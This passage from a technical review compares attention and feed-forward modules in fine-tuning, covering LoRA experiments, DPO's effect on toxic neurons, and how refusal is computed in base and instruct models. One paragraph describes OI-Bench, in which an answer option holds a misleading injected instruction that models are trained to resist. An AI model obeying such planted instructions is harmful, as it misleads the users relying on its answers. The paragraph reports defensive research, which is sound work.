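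The researchers didn't train attention alone. They focused on feed-forward modules because these transform features and should therefore suit safety training. An attention-only comparison would have tested a hypothesis close to this one. Without it, the experiment shows that attention adapters are unnecessary here, but they might also have been sufficient. The favourable trade-off disappeared when the researchers used LoRA to safety-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter instruction model that had no special reasoning training.

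### Learning and forgetting in multimodal models

Training only attention looks considerably better when side effects are counted. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained the selected weights directly instead of adding adapters. They taught three image-reading assistants five skills in sequence: identifying birds, counting objects, answering questions about medical images, reading text in images and telling the time from clocks. They also tracked performance on eight benchmarks of general ability that were not part of the training.

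The table gives the average gain on each new skill, followed by the change on the general benchmarks at the end of the sequence, both in percentage points.

| Weights trained | LLaVA-OneVision | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | +31.8 / −23.3 | +36.2 / −35.9 | +16.8 / −24.6 |
| Attention | +24.9 / −0.6 | +28.3 / −7.7 | +16.1 / +0.6 |
| Feed-forward | +31.1 / −15.7 | +34.9 / −16.3 | +17.7 / −10.9 |
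| Feed-forward gate and up | +30.5 / −2.1 | +28.0 / −8.7 | +16.8 / −4.6 |

Attention-only training produced 80% to 91% as much learning as feed-forward-only training and lost far less general ability. In LLaVA-OneVision, freezing the attention output matrices while training the query, key and value matrices reduced the gain from 24.9 to 14.9 points.

In LLaVA-OneVision, training only the gate and up matrices gave nearly all the learning of the full feed-forward module with little forgetting. Together these matrices have more weights than attention, which suggests that attention did not forget less simply because it has fewer weights and learned less. The heavy forgetting from training the full module seems to depend on training the down matrices, which set what each neuron adds to the module's output.

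Zhu and colleagues argue that much of this forgetting is a bias towards the answer format of the most recently learned skill. To test this, they trained LLaVA-OneVision to count and then asked it to caption ordinary images. They recorded the probability of the most likely number word at each position in the caption. Feed-forward training raised this probability sharply, and the model produced captions such as "There are 2 photos in the photo". Attention training left the probability near its original level. Across methods and training steps, the size of the bias had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the loss of general ability.

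Training feed-forward weights doesn't have to produce the bias. Feed-forward training largely preserved the general scores when it included a penalty for departing from the earlier model's output probabilities. Some of the lost ability also returned after training on a different skill, which suggests that the weights had not simply lost the information.

These models were already instruction-tuned assistants learning specialised visual skills, so the numbers may not apply to turning a base model into an assistant. But they show that two models can learn the same skill through different modules and then behave quite differently on other tasks. Training the whole language model caused even more forgetting than training only the feed-forward modules. This hints that unrestricted tuning relies heavily on the kind of change that feed-forward training makes, although forgetting is only indirect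 evidence of where the weights changed.

### Hybrid models where attention came out ahead

The clearest exception to the feed-forward advantage comes from small hybrid models, which combine attention with recurrent modules such as the Mamba layers in Nemotron-3.5. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Where Should LoRA Go?*, compared adapters in two of them. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 recurrent layers interleaved with 6 attention layers, while Falcon-H1-0.5B runs both modules in parallel in each of its 36 layers. Attention makes up only 4.4% of the weights in the Qwen model and 6.4% in Falcon.

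After training on 2,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the models scored as follows on other GSM8K problems:

| Modules adapted | Qwen adapter | Qwen score | Falcon adapter | Falcon score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.7% | – | 38.3% |
| Attention | 1.08 million | 39.8% | 2.21 million | 55.5% |
| Feed-forward | 5.31 million | 38.3% | 5.31 million | 50.8% |
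| Recurrent | 4.43 million | 14.8% | 2.52 million | 46.9% |
| Attention and feed-forward | 6.39 million | 14.8% | 7.52 million | 49.2% |
| All three | 10.82 million | 37.5% | 11.47 million | 50.4% |

Attention did best in both models despite having the smallest adapter, which counts against any general rule that the modules with the most weights are best to train.

It is less clear that attention beats feed-forward modules here. The test used at most 256 problems, so attention's lead in the Qwen model is at most four answers. The lead in Falcon is larger, at about 5 points. But Borobia and colleagues' confidence interval for a similar GSM8K gap in Falcon, between attention and all modules after training on conversations, ran from −1.2 to 12.9 points, which includes zero. They also trained each set-up only once and used the same learning rate for all of them. A rate that suits a small attention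 adapter may be too high for an adapter ten times as large.

The Qwen scores are also odd. Attention and feed-forward adapters each raised the score on their own, but together they halved the original score, and adding recurrent adapters to that combination brought it back to 37.5%. This pattern is hard to explain by a division of labour between modules. Borobia and colleagues reject a failed training run as the explanation because scores on three other benchmarks stayed normal. However, those benchmarks are multiple-choice and might not detect a problem with writing out a solution. I would want to see several runs and a sweep of learning rates before drawing a conclusion about hybrids in general.

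They also trained the models on UltraChat, a set of general conversations that is closer to ordinary instruction tuning data. They measured how this affected the benchmarks, but not whether it improved instruction following. The Qwen model's GSM8K score fell by 4 points with attention adapters and by 15 with feed-forward adapters, in line with the multimodal results. After training on code, though, it fell by 11 points with attention adapters and 9 with feed-forward ones. Whether attention adapters cause less forgetting may therefore depend on the training data.

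### Where an update sits and what passes it on

Tests on a model's activations can show large effects from modules whose weights did not change in training. Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with adapters on only the query, key and value matrices, leaving the feed-forward weights unchanged. They then intervened on the output of one attention or feed-forward module at a time and recorded how much the probability of the model's top token changed. Feed-forward modules accounted for 58.4% of the total effect across four datasets.

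This can happen because a feed-forward module responds to whatever attention adds to the residual stream. Suppose tuning changes one attention module so that it adds 1 unit of some signal, and three frozen feed-forward modules follow. Each adds as much of the signal as it receives, so the total grows from 1 to 2, then 4, then 8. Restoring the attention module's original output removes all 8 units. Restoring the original output of any one feed-forward module removes 4, because the signal then doubles only twice. The measured effects are 8 for attention and $3\times4=12$ for the feed-forward modules, which gives the feed-forward modules a 60% share even though tuning changed only attention weights.

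In the example, the individual effects add up to 20, but the tuning produced a total change of only 8, so these shares are not portions of a fixed whole.

Much of the 58.4% may have little to do with tuning. Zuo and colleagues also measured 56% to 60% for feed-forward modules without an adapter, on the three datasets for which they report such measurements. Interfering with a feed-forward module disturbs the prediction even in an untuned model.

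In a better-targeted follow-up experiment, they ran the model with its adapters switched off, recorded each module's output, and substituted the recorded outputs one at a time into a run with the adapters on. Each substitution undoes only the adapters' change to that module's output. The feed-forward share was 62% to 64%, and a second adapter of higher rank gave nearly the same result, so the feed-forward modules passed on much of the adapters' effect. Zuo and colleagues call this mediation, and it can happen even if every changed weight is in attention.

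They also switched off the adapters on one kind of attention matrix at a time, which tests the updates themselves. The value adapters, which change what heads copy, accounted for about 46% of the summed effect. The query and key adapters, which change where heads attend, accounted for about 27% each, giving them a slightly larger combined share.

### Learning with a restriction and without one

Training only one type of module therefore shows whether that type is enough to learn a behaviour, but not how much it would contribute in ordinary tuning. In the two-weight example, attention-only training eventually reaches the target, but attention supplies 10% of the change when both weights are trained.

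Xue and Mirzasoleiman's safety experiment shows a similar gap in a real model. Rank-1 feed-forward adapters were enough to teach refusal, yet full tuning on the same kind of data changed the weights in many directions. The researchers measured this with the stable rank,

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{\sigma_{\max}(\Delta)^2}$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of the change. It equals 1 when the whole change lies along one direction and 40 when it is spread evenly over 40. In most layers of the 14B model, it was between about 40 and 100. Some of that extra change may have been useless for refusal, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that it damaged reasoning. In either case, the smallest sufficient update is a poor description of what full tuning did.

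For the same reason, although feed-forward-only adapters nearly matched adapters on everything, the attention adapters in the larger set-up may have taken over part of a job that the feed-forward adapters could have done alone. LoRA makes this fairly easy to test. After training adapters on both kinds of module together, researchers can switch off each kind in turn and measure how well the model performs with the other. If performance collapsed in both cases, the model would have learned to rely on the two together, even though one kind was enough when trained alone.

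## Preference tuning that makes models less toxic

Most experiments so far concern instruction tuning. For preference tuning, researchers have most closely studied a narrow case, in which DPO makes a model less likely to continue a prompt with insults or obscenities. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) traced this effect to feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 medium, an older model with 355 million parameters, and did a shorter analysis of Llama-2-7B. They concluded that DPO barely changes the neurons behind toxic text but makes them fire less. Later work found that this explains only part of the drop in toxicity.

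### Finding toxic neurons

Neurons in GPT-2 have no gate. Each has an input vector $k$ and an output vector $v$, and adds

$$m\,v,\qquad m=\mathrm{GeLU}(x\cdot k)$$

to the residual stream. GeLU is much like SiLU, and turns negative inputs into small negative numbers. The number $m$ is the neuron's activation.

Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the last layer's residual stream, on 561,808 online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. The probe's weights form a direction in the residual stream that represents toxicity. The researchers then selected the 128 of GPT-2's 98,304 neurons whose output vectors had the highest cosine similarity to this direction. When they converted the top vectors into words, they got swear words, insults and sexual terms.

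To test whether these vectors affect behaviour, the researchers used 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit extremely toxic text and scored the continuations with an automated classifier. Unmodified GPT-2 scored 0.453. Subtracting the output vector of one neuron in layer 19 from the last layer's residual stream lowered the score to 0.305, and subtracting the probe direction lowered it to 0.245. The researchers chose how much of the neuron's vector to subtract, so the drop of about a third doesn't necessarily mean that the neuron is responsible for a third of the toxicity.

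The DPO training data consisted of 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-2 wrote both continuations in each pair, the preferred one normally and the rejected one with its activations steered towards the probe direction. DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208, with only a small loss in general language quality.

The same probe therefore helped select the toxic neurons and produce the text that DPO trained the model to avoid. This may make the probe direction look more important than it would be if DPO had used human judgements of toxicity.

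### A shift that keeps neurons from firing

After DPO, every parameter in GPT-2 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, including the toxic neurons' input and output vectors. Yet those neurons had lower average activations on the toxic prompts. If a neuron's input vector $k$ hardly changed, most of the drop in $x\cdot k$ must come from $x$, the neuron's input from the residual stream.

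Lee and colleagues measured this change just before the feed-forward module in layer 19:

$$\delta=x_{\text{DPO}}-x_{\text{GPT-2}}$$

Across prompts, the residual stream moved in a consistent direction, away from the region where the layer's most toxic neuron fires strongly.

They then compared $\delta$ with the changes in output vectors in earlier layers. In the layers approaching layer 19, most output vectors had moved in the opposite direction to $\delta$. Most of these neurons are inactive on a given prompt, and GeLU gives inactive neurons slightly negative activations. Multiplying a change by a negative activation reverses its direction, so these changes still push the residual stream along $\delta$.

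Such changes can add up, though each is small. Suppose DPO rotates an output vector of length 1 until its cosine similarity with the original is 0.99. The rotated vector has a new component, perpendicular to the original, of length $\sqrt{1-0.99^2}\approx0.14$. At an activation of −0.02, this component adds only 0.0028 to the residual stream, with its direction reversed.

Now take 1,000 such neurons and a later toxic neuron whose input vector $k$ also has length 1. Before DPO, $x\cdot k=2$. The result depends on whether the sideways components agree:

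| Output vectors changed | Change in $x\cdot k$ | New $x\cdot k$ | Toxic neuron's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0 | 1.95 |
| One, towards $k$ | −0.003 | 2.0 | 1.95 |
| 1,000, in random directions | about ±0.003 | 2.0 | 1.95 |
| 1,000, all towards $k$ | −2.8 | −0.8 | −0.17 |

For the random case, we assume a residual stream with 1,024 dimensions, as in GPT-2 medium. Random changes mostly cancel out or are orthogonal to $k$, but coordinated changes of the same size switch the neuron off.

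The real changes were probably much smaller than in this example, since Lee and colleagues report an average norm difference below 0.00001 for nearly all parameters. Producing the shift with such small changes would require more neurons, stronger activations or contributions from other weights.

They also multiplied the input vectors of seven toxic neurons by 10 in the DPO model. Toxicity returned to 0.458, about the same as before DPO, so the model had clearly kept the ability to write toxic text. But this is weaker evidence that DPO worked by quieting those neurons, because making them respond ten times as strongly might make almost any version of GPT-2 more toxic. Making the same change to the original model would have been a useful control.

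In Llama-2, both the gate and up parts of the toxic neurons' activations fell, but earlier output vectors didn't show the same pattern of changes. Setting the gates of as few as eight toxic neurons to 1 raised toxicity from 0.138 to 0.217, and tripling the up part raised it to 0.244. Before DPO, the model scored 0.359, so these interventions undid 36% and 48% of DPO's effect, compared with all of it in GPT-2.

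### How much the toxic neurons explain

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation on GPT-2 medium and three newer base models. They trained each model with DPO on the pairs from Lee and colleagues, then selected the 256 neurons whose output vectors were closest to that model's toxicity probe.

Next, they patched those neurons' activations in the original model to their average values after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by lowering toxic neurons' activations, this should reduce toxicity about as much as DPO does.

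| | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Original with 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's reduction | 24% | 3% | 2% | 16% |

(They used a different toxicity classifier, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.)

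Patching reproduced even less of the reduction when a neuron counted as toxic only if its output vector's top ten words included a toxic one. The share was 20% in GPT-2 and at most 2% in the other models.

So the original explanation is incomplete, especially for Llama and Gemma. Toxic neurons still have an effect far disproportionate to their number. Patching the 256 neurons, which make up about 0.26% of feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 and 0.06% in Mistral, reproduced 24% and 16% of DPO's effect, respectively.

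The percentages depend heavily on the method. Two earlier versions of the study gave different figures for the toxic neurons' share: *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* put it at 31.8%, and *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO* put it at 4.9%. Both used projections onto a probe, which measure movement along one direction in the residual stream. The patching results are more informative because they measure the toxicity of the text itself.

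### Neurons that lower and raise toxicity

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's contribution along the probe direction $w$ fell:

$$\Delta_i=\left(m_i^{\text{before}}v_i^{\text{before}}-m_i^{\text{after}}v_i^{\text{after}}\right)\cdot\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

A positive $\Delta_i$ means that the neuron now pushes less towards toxicity, or more against it. $\Delta_i$ was positive for 58% of neurons in GPT-2 and 52% to 53% in the other models, and the remaining neurons moved the other way. In this account, DPO makes small changes to activations throughout the feed-forward layers, and toxicity falls because the reductions slightly outweigh the increases.

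The neurons with a positive $\Delta_i$ fall into four groups, according to whether their output vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether their activation was positive or negative before DPO. Lee and colleagues' explanation covers only neurons that point towards toxicity and had positive activations. In GPT-2, these made up 7% of the neurons that lowered toxicity, while 51% pointed away from toxicity and had negative activations. Neurons in this larger group push towards toxicity, and DPO weakens the push by bringing their activations closer to zero. In Llama, each of the four groups made up about a quarter.

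The signs of the activations may also explain why Lee and colleagues found their pattern in GPT-2 but not in Llama-2. Their mechanism depends on negative activations to reverse the changes in output vectors. Yang and colleagues reported that about 87% of GPT-2's neurons had negative average activations, compared with about 50% in each of the three newer models. Like Llama-2, those models have gated neurons, whose activations can easily have either sign.

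Patching all four groups lowered toxicity to 0.139 in GPT-2, 0.278 in Llama, 0.260 in Gemma and 0.138 in Mistral. The reduction was close to DPO's in two models and greater in the other two. Patching only the neurons that had moved towards toxicity raised the scores to between 0.536 and 0.853.

These results are less conclusive than they look, because Yang and colleagues selected neurons by the outcome they were trying to explain. If unrelated training changed every neuron's activation at random, about half of the changes would still reduce the projection onto the toxicity direction, and patching only that half would probably make the model less toxic. A better test would patch every feed-forward neuron at once and compare the result with DPO, or repeat the selection after training unrelated to toxicity. They don't report either test.

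Yang and colleagues' correlations give some reason to doubt that DPO systematically suppresses neurons that point towards toxicity. If it did, neurons closer to the probe direction should show larger drops in activation, but the correlation was only 0.001 to 0.004 across the four models. Random changes would typically produce correlations of 0.001 to 0.003 with this many neurons, and only Mistral's result had a p-value below 0.05, at 0.045. Yang and colleagues call the shifts "largely random".

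DPO roughly halved toxicity, so it must have changed the model in some systematic way. The correlation gives every neuron equal weight, so it could miss an effect concentrated in a few influential ones. A probe of the last layer may also miss changes in early layers that affect toxicity through later modules.

In Mistral, patching 256 toxic neurons lowered the score to 0.455, whereas patching about 71,000 previously active neurons that pointed towards toxicity lowered it only to 0.502. The percentages are therefore effects of particular interventions and can't be added up as each group's share of the total reduction.

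A separate experiment avoids the selection problem because it uses no activations from the DPO model. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1%, choosing the direction of each change from the neuron's output vector and the sign of its activation. Toxicity fell to between 0.125 and 0.241, which matched or beat DPO in every model, although scores on a test of continuing Wikipedia sentences fell slightly. Small, coordinated changes across many neurons can therefore be enough to make a model less toxic, but it is less certain that DPO coordinates them in this way.

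### Separating attention from feed-forward changes

Neither study shows whether the changed weights that matter are in attention or feed-forward modules. The shift that Lee and colleagues measured at layer 19 is the sum of changes in everything added earlier:

$$\delta=\Delta\text{embedding}+\sum_{l\le19}\Delta\text{attention}_l+\sum_{l<19}\Delta\text{feed-forward}_l$$

They compared $\delta$ only with changes in feed-forward output vectors. The comparison shows that those vectors moved in a helpful direction, but not how much they contributed to the shift. Attention could have contributed a large part of it.

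Their measurements of weight change don't settle the matter. If two matrices have equal norms and cosine similarity $c$, the relative change between them is

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert}=\sqrt{2(1-c)}$$

A similarity of 0.991 corresponds to a relative change of 13%, and a similarity of 0.999999 to one of 0.14%. The first change is almost a hundred times as large as the second, but both similarities are above 0.99, so the shared threshold can't show which kind of module changed more.

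Yang and colleagues studied activations, which raises a different problem. The change in one neuron's output has two parts:

$$m'v'-mv=m(v'-v)+(m'-m)v'$$

where the primes mark values after DPO. The first part comes from the neuron's changed output weights. The second comes from its changed activation, which may be due to its own input weights or to any earlier module that altered the residual stream. Small activation shifts throughout the feed-forward layers are thus compatible with attention weights as the carrier, as they were in the LoRA experiment by Zuo and colleagues.

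As with the Llama heads, the most direct test would be to restore the original attention weights in one copy of the tuned model and the original feed-forward weights in another, then measure the toxicity of each copy.

A newer theory of DPO also leaves the question open. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, analysed the direction in which each preference pair initially pushes the weights:

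$$\Phi=\beta\left[\nabla\log p(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log p(y_l\mid x)\right]$$

Here $\nabla$ gives the slope with respect to every weight. When the preferred and rejected responses begin with the same words, the slopes for those words cancel. In models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, more than 90% of the entries in $\Phi$ were close to zero.

This is compatible with the widespread shifts that Yang and colleagues found, because a few changed weights can affect many activations. The theory assumes plain gradient descent, but both toxicity studies used an optimiser called RMSprop, which divides each weight's slope by that slope's recent typical size, so weights with small slopes can move almost as far as weights with large ones. The theory also treats all the weights as one long list, so it doesn't predict whether the larger entries should be in attention or feed-forward modules.

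### Attention after preference tuning

Fewer studies measure attention after preference tuning. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares models' attention patterns to identify which model another was derived from. On this measure, versions of Llama-2-7B trained with DPO or PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, kept a similarity of at least 0.9992 to the original. The similarity of their output scores fell to 0.67–0.71 after DPO. Attention can therefore look almost unchanged overall even when the output changes considerably. But a measure used to trace a model's origin should change little with further training, so this one may be insensitive to the changes that matter most here.

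Liou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *OI-Bench*, found a more visible change in a task unrelated to toxicity. They gave models multiple-choice questions with an extra option, E, that contained a misleading instruction. One version was a warning that any other answer would score zero. They then trained Qwen3-8B to resist such instructions, once with DPO and once with PPO.

DPO trained the model to prefer responses that ignored or rejected the instruction over ones that followed it or were swayed by it. For PPO, another language model scored how well each response resisted the instruction. Before this training, adding option E turned 18.3% of correct answers into wrong ones. This fell to 15.4% after DPO and 14.3% after PPO. The improvement was larger on a test of choosing software tools, where the rate fell from 13.0% to 8.7% after DPO and 4.7% after PPO.

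The researchers also measured how strongly each attention head drew on option E just before the answer, compared with its average for options A to D. In the original model, many heads in the deeper layers drew more on E than on the other options. PPO reduced this difference fairly evenly across the deeper heads, while DPO also reduced it but left a pattern concentrated in fewer heads. Attention to the ordinary options changed too, so training did more than reduce attention to E.

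Liou and colleagues present these differences as heat maps without a summary figure, so it is hard to judge their size or relate them to the modest improvement in answers. Option E is also often much longer than the others. If the measure adds up attention over all of an option's tokens, E's length could explain part of the original preference for it, though not why the preference fell after training. The text before the answer may also have changed, and a model that has just written that option E is a trick may attend to it less.

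Liou and colleagues put LoRA adapters on both attention and feed-forward matrices, so the maps don't show which weights caused the change. Switching off only the attention adapters and measuring the same heads again would show how much of the change depends on those adapters.

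## Refusal in 18 pairs of base and instruct models

Developers also train assistants to refuse harmful requests. The model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and decline only the harmful ones. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured these two abilities separately in 18 pairs, each consisting of a base model and the instruct model (the assistant) trained from it. Nine pairs come from the Qwen family, six from Gemma and three from Llama, and the models have 1 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers conclude that models use attention to recognise harm and feed-forward modules to produce refusals, and that tuning mainly strengthens the refusals.

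### Measuring recognition and refusal writing

Both measures use the vector that a module adds to the residual stream at the last token before the answer. The requests came from JailbreakBench, which pairs 100 harmful requests with similarly worded harmless ones.

To measure recognition, Weng and colleagues trained a linear probe for each module on 70 of the pairs. From the module's output $u$, the probe predicts whether the request is harmful:

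$$\hat y=\sigma(w\cdot u+b)$$

They tested it on the other 30 pairs and reported the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

To measure refusal, they converted a residual vector $h$ into token scores $z(h)$, as though $h$ had come from the last layer. They then compared eight refusal tokens $\mathcal R$, such as "I", "Sorry" and "cannot", with eight compliance tokens $\mathcal C$, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Step":

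$$\mathrm{RES}(h)=\log\sum_{r\in\mathcal R}e^{z_r(h)}-\log\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}e^{z_c(h)}$$

This is the log of the odds of a refusal token over a compliance token. A module's refusal writing is the change it makes to this score, and the main results use the difference in average writing between harmful and harmless requests:

$$\mathrm{RWS}=\mathrm{RES}(h+u)-\mathrm{RES}(h),\qquad \Delta\mathrm{RWS}=\overline{\mathrm{RWS}}_{\text{harmful}}-\overline{\mathrm{RWS}}_{\text{harmless}}$$

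Suppose a module multiplies the odds of refusal by 16 for harmful requests and by 2 for harmless ones. Its writing is $\log 16\approx2.77$ for harmful requests and $\log 2\approx0.69$ for harmless ones, so the difference, $\Delta\mathrm{RWS}$, is 2.08. A module that multiplied the odds by the same factor for every request would score 0.

If all prompts end in the same token, the $\Delta\mathrm{RWS}$ values of all modules add up to the gap in the model's final output. This total must therefore be larger after tuning in any model that learns to open with "I cannot" only for harmful requests, so the informative result is how the total divides between attention and feed-forward modules. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, feed-forward modules contribute 12.32 and attention −0.05, which means the odds of refusal are typically about 200,000 times higher after a harmful request than after a harmless one.

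### Harmfulness is readable in base models

The AUC, averaged over layers, was higher for attention modules than for feed-forward modules in all 36 models, and the gap was largest in the early layers. Adding the output of early attention modules also made harmful and harmless requests easier to separate in the residual stream. Adding the feed-forward outputs made little difference or slightly reduced the separation, even though they also contained information about harm.

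Attention leads partly because Weng and colleagues measured at the last token, which information from earlier tokens can reach only through attention, as in the Llama patching experiments. A feed-forward module at an earlier token may have identified "bomb" as dangerous, but the result would be attributed to attention because attention moved it to the last token. The probes therefore show that attention carries information about harm, but not that it recognises the harm.

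Tuning did not systematically raise the AUC of either the attention or the feed-forward modules. The gap between them was wider in the instruct models mainly because the feed-forward AUC had fallen. So the base models could already distinguish harmful requests. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that base models also refuse 15% to 48% of them.

The internal mechanism for refusal seems to change much more. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that the direction representing refusal differs between base and tuned models, whereas the one representing truthfulness stays very similar. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.155 between the refusal mechanism after tuning and its precursor before tuning. This is about twice the similarity for a matched control, which suggests a weak precursor.

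### Refusal writing before and after tuning

Weng and colleagues call the sum of $\Delta\mathrm{RWS}$ over layers a module type's net writing. It changed as follows, with arrows running from base to instruct models:

| | Feed-forward | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which net writing rose | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Negative writing per unit of positive writing | 0.78 → 0.32 | 1.66 → 1.20 |
| Specificity to refusal | 1.10 → 4.20 | 0.77 → 1.63 |
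| Pairs in which specificity rose | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

Feed-forward net writing also exceeded attention's in every instruct model. If each pair were an independent coin toss, attention would rise in at least 12 of 18 pairs about 12% of the time, so the attention result is only weak evidence of a general increase. The feed-forward result, which held in all 18 pairs, would occur about once in 260,000 trials. Models from the same family aren't independent, so that figure overstates the certainty, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

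Some layers push towards refusal and others push against it, as the second row of the table shows. For attention, the ratio stayed above 1, so its negative contributions still outweighed its positive ones after tuning.

Specificity compares positive writing towards refusal with positive writing towards arbitrary words:

$$\mathrm{Spec}=\frac{P(\mathcal R,\mathcal C)}{\operatorname{median}_j P(\mathcal R_j,\mathcal C_j)},\qquad P=\sum_{\text{layers}}\max(\Delta\mathrm{RWS},0)$$

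The denominator uses 16 random control vocabularies of the same size, half of them also matched for the length of the tokens' output vectors. A value near 1 means no preference for the refusal vocabulary. By this measure, tuning also affected attention in every pair, though less strongly. However, the controls are a rather weak test, because most random tokens seldom begin an answer, while "I", "Sure" and "Here" often do. Control sets made of other common openings would be stricter.

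The results could also depend on the chosen tokens, so Weng and colleagues repeated the analysis in three models with three other token sets, two of which they built from words the models used when they refused or complied. With the original set included, this gave 12 combinations of model and token set. Feed-forward net writing was higher after tuning in all 12 and exceeded attention's in 11. The exception was Qwen3-8B with one of the new sets, where attention's net writing was slightly higher (7.73 versus 7.16).

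In six Qwen models that can reason before answering, harmfulness remained readable during the reasoning, but feed-forward refusal writing stayed low until just before the answer, when it jumped to a median of 16.76. The low values are partly expected, because the measure counts only words that could come next, and a model in the middle of reasoning is seldom about to write "Sorry".

### Giving both models the same text

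The final quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23.01% of positive feed-forward writing in base models, about what an even spread would produce, and 63.86% in instruct models. Only the instruct models received their usual chat template, so the difference may come partly from the prompt format.

Weng and colleagues checked this in six pairs, five from the main comparison plus Gemma-4-12B. They gave both models in a pair the same plain text, which labelled the request and ended with a cue for the response. They took the measurements at the final colon.

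| Model | Feed-forward net writing, base | Instruct | Share from final quarter, base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.11 | 6.17 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.89 | 14.65 | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.66 | 1.06 | 33% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.67 | 4.68 | 50% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.99 | 5.58 | 21% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.72 | 7.83 | 20% | 15% |

Feed-forward writing rose in all six pairs, although only slightly in Qwen3.5-9B. The share from the final quarter of layers rose in only two. The shift towards late layers therefore depends heavily on the chat format, while the increase in strength depends less on it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a feed-forward total of 12.32 with its chat template and about half that with plain text.

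The published control covers only feed-forward modules. It confirms that their writing increases, but it doesn't test whether attention's increase is still smaller than theirs when the inputs match.

### From early attention to later feed-forward output

To test whether attention and feed-forward modules work in sequence, Weng and colleagues used activation patching in instruct models. They ran a harmless request but replaced the outputs of selected attention layers with those from the matching harmful request, or did the reverse. They then repeated the run while also restoring the original outputs of selected feed-forward modules, nearly all of them in later layers. With $S$ for the final refusal score, the effect splits exactly into two parts:

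$$S_{\text{patched}}-S_{\text{clean}}=\big(S_{\text{patched}}-S_{\text{restored}}\big)+\big(S_{\text{restored}}-S_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

The first bracket, which is the part that restoration removes, made up 82% to 87% of the effect without reasoning in Gemma-4-12B and 65% to 69% in Qwen3-8B, but only 11% to 19% in Qwen3.5-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it made up 64% in the one direction where patching attention had a clear effect.

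Patching attention also changed the answers. Gemma-4-12B refused 14 of 100 harmless requests in ordinary runs, 58 when the researchers patched in attention outputs from harmful requests, and 16 when they also restored the feed-forward outputs. In the reasoning runs, patching attention alone changed few answers.

Restoring any later output might weaken the effect, so they also compared feed-forward and attention restoration at the same later layers, using 50 pairs that they had not used to choose the layers:

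| Model | Effect removed by restoring feed-forward outputs | Effect removed by restoring attention outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.5% | −15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.4% | −34.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 82.8% | 19.2% |

A negative number means that restoration made the effect larger. Later feed-forward modules clearly pass on more of the signal than later attention. The exact layers matter less in some models. In one of Gemma's two directions, for example, a random set of later feed-forward modules removed 84% of the effect, compared with 87% for the selected set.

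Attention may still play a crucial role in refusal that the refusal-writing score doesn't measure. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) describes a "gate" head in a middle layer of Qwen3-8B that starts the process leading to refusal, and later heads that amplify its signal. The gate has little direct effect on the output and cannot produce a refusal without later computation. Such a head could be essential to refusal and still have a refusal-writing score near zero.

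### Changed outputs and unchanged weights

The increase in feed-forward writing doesn't show that tuning stored refusal in feed-forward weights. Let $F$ and $F'$ be a feed-forward module before and after tuning, and $x$ and $x'$ its inputs in the two models. The change in its output is

$$F'(x')-F(x)=\big[F(x')-F(x)\big]+\big[F'(x')-F(x')\big]$$

The first bracket is the old weights' response to the new input, and the second is the effect of the changed weights. Either can increase refusal writing.

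The measure tends to attribute a change to the module that turns a signal into words, even if another module produced the signal. Suppose tuning changes only an early attention head, which raises a harm signal from 0.2 to 1. If a late feed-forward module adds 5 units of refusal for every unit of that signal, feed-forward writing rises from 1 to 5, although no feed-forward weight has changed. Attention's measured writing stays at zero if the output layer can't turn the raw signal into words.

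The patching experiments don't settle the matter either, because they exchange outputs within a tuned model. Settling it requires exchanging weights.

### Transplanting safety-tuned weights

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, did this with RealSafe-R1-7B, which its developers had made by training a Qwen-based reasoning model on about 15,000 safety examples. The researchers copied either all its attention matrices or all its feed-forward matrices into the original reasoning model. They tested the results on 100 harmful prompts that RealSafe refused and the original answered, so two of the four numbers below follow from the selection:

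| Refusals out of 100 | Original feed-forward weights | Safety-tuned feed-forward weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Original attention weights** | 0 | 61 |
| **Safety-tuned attention weights** | 8 | 100 |

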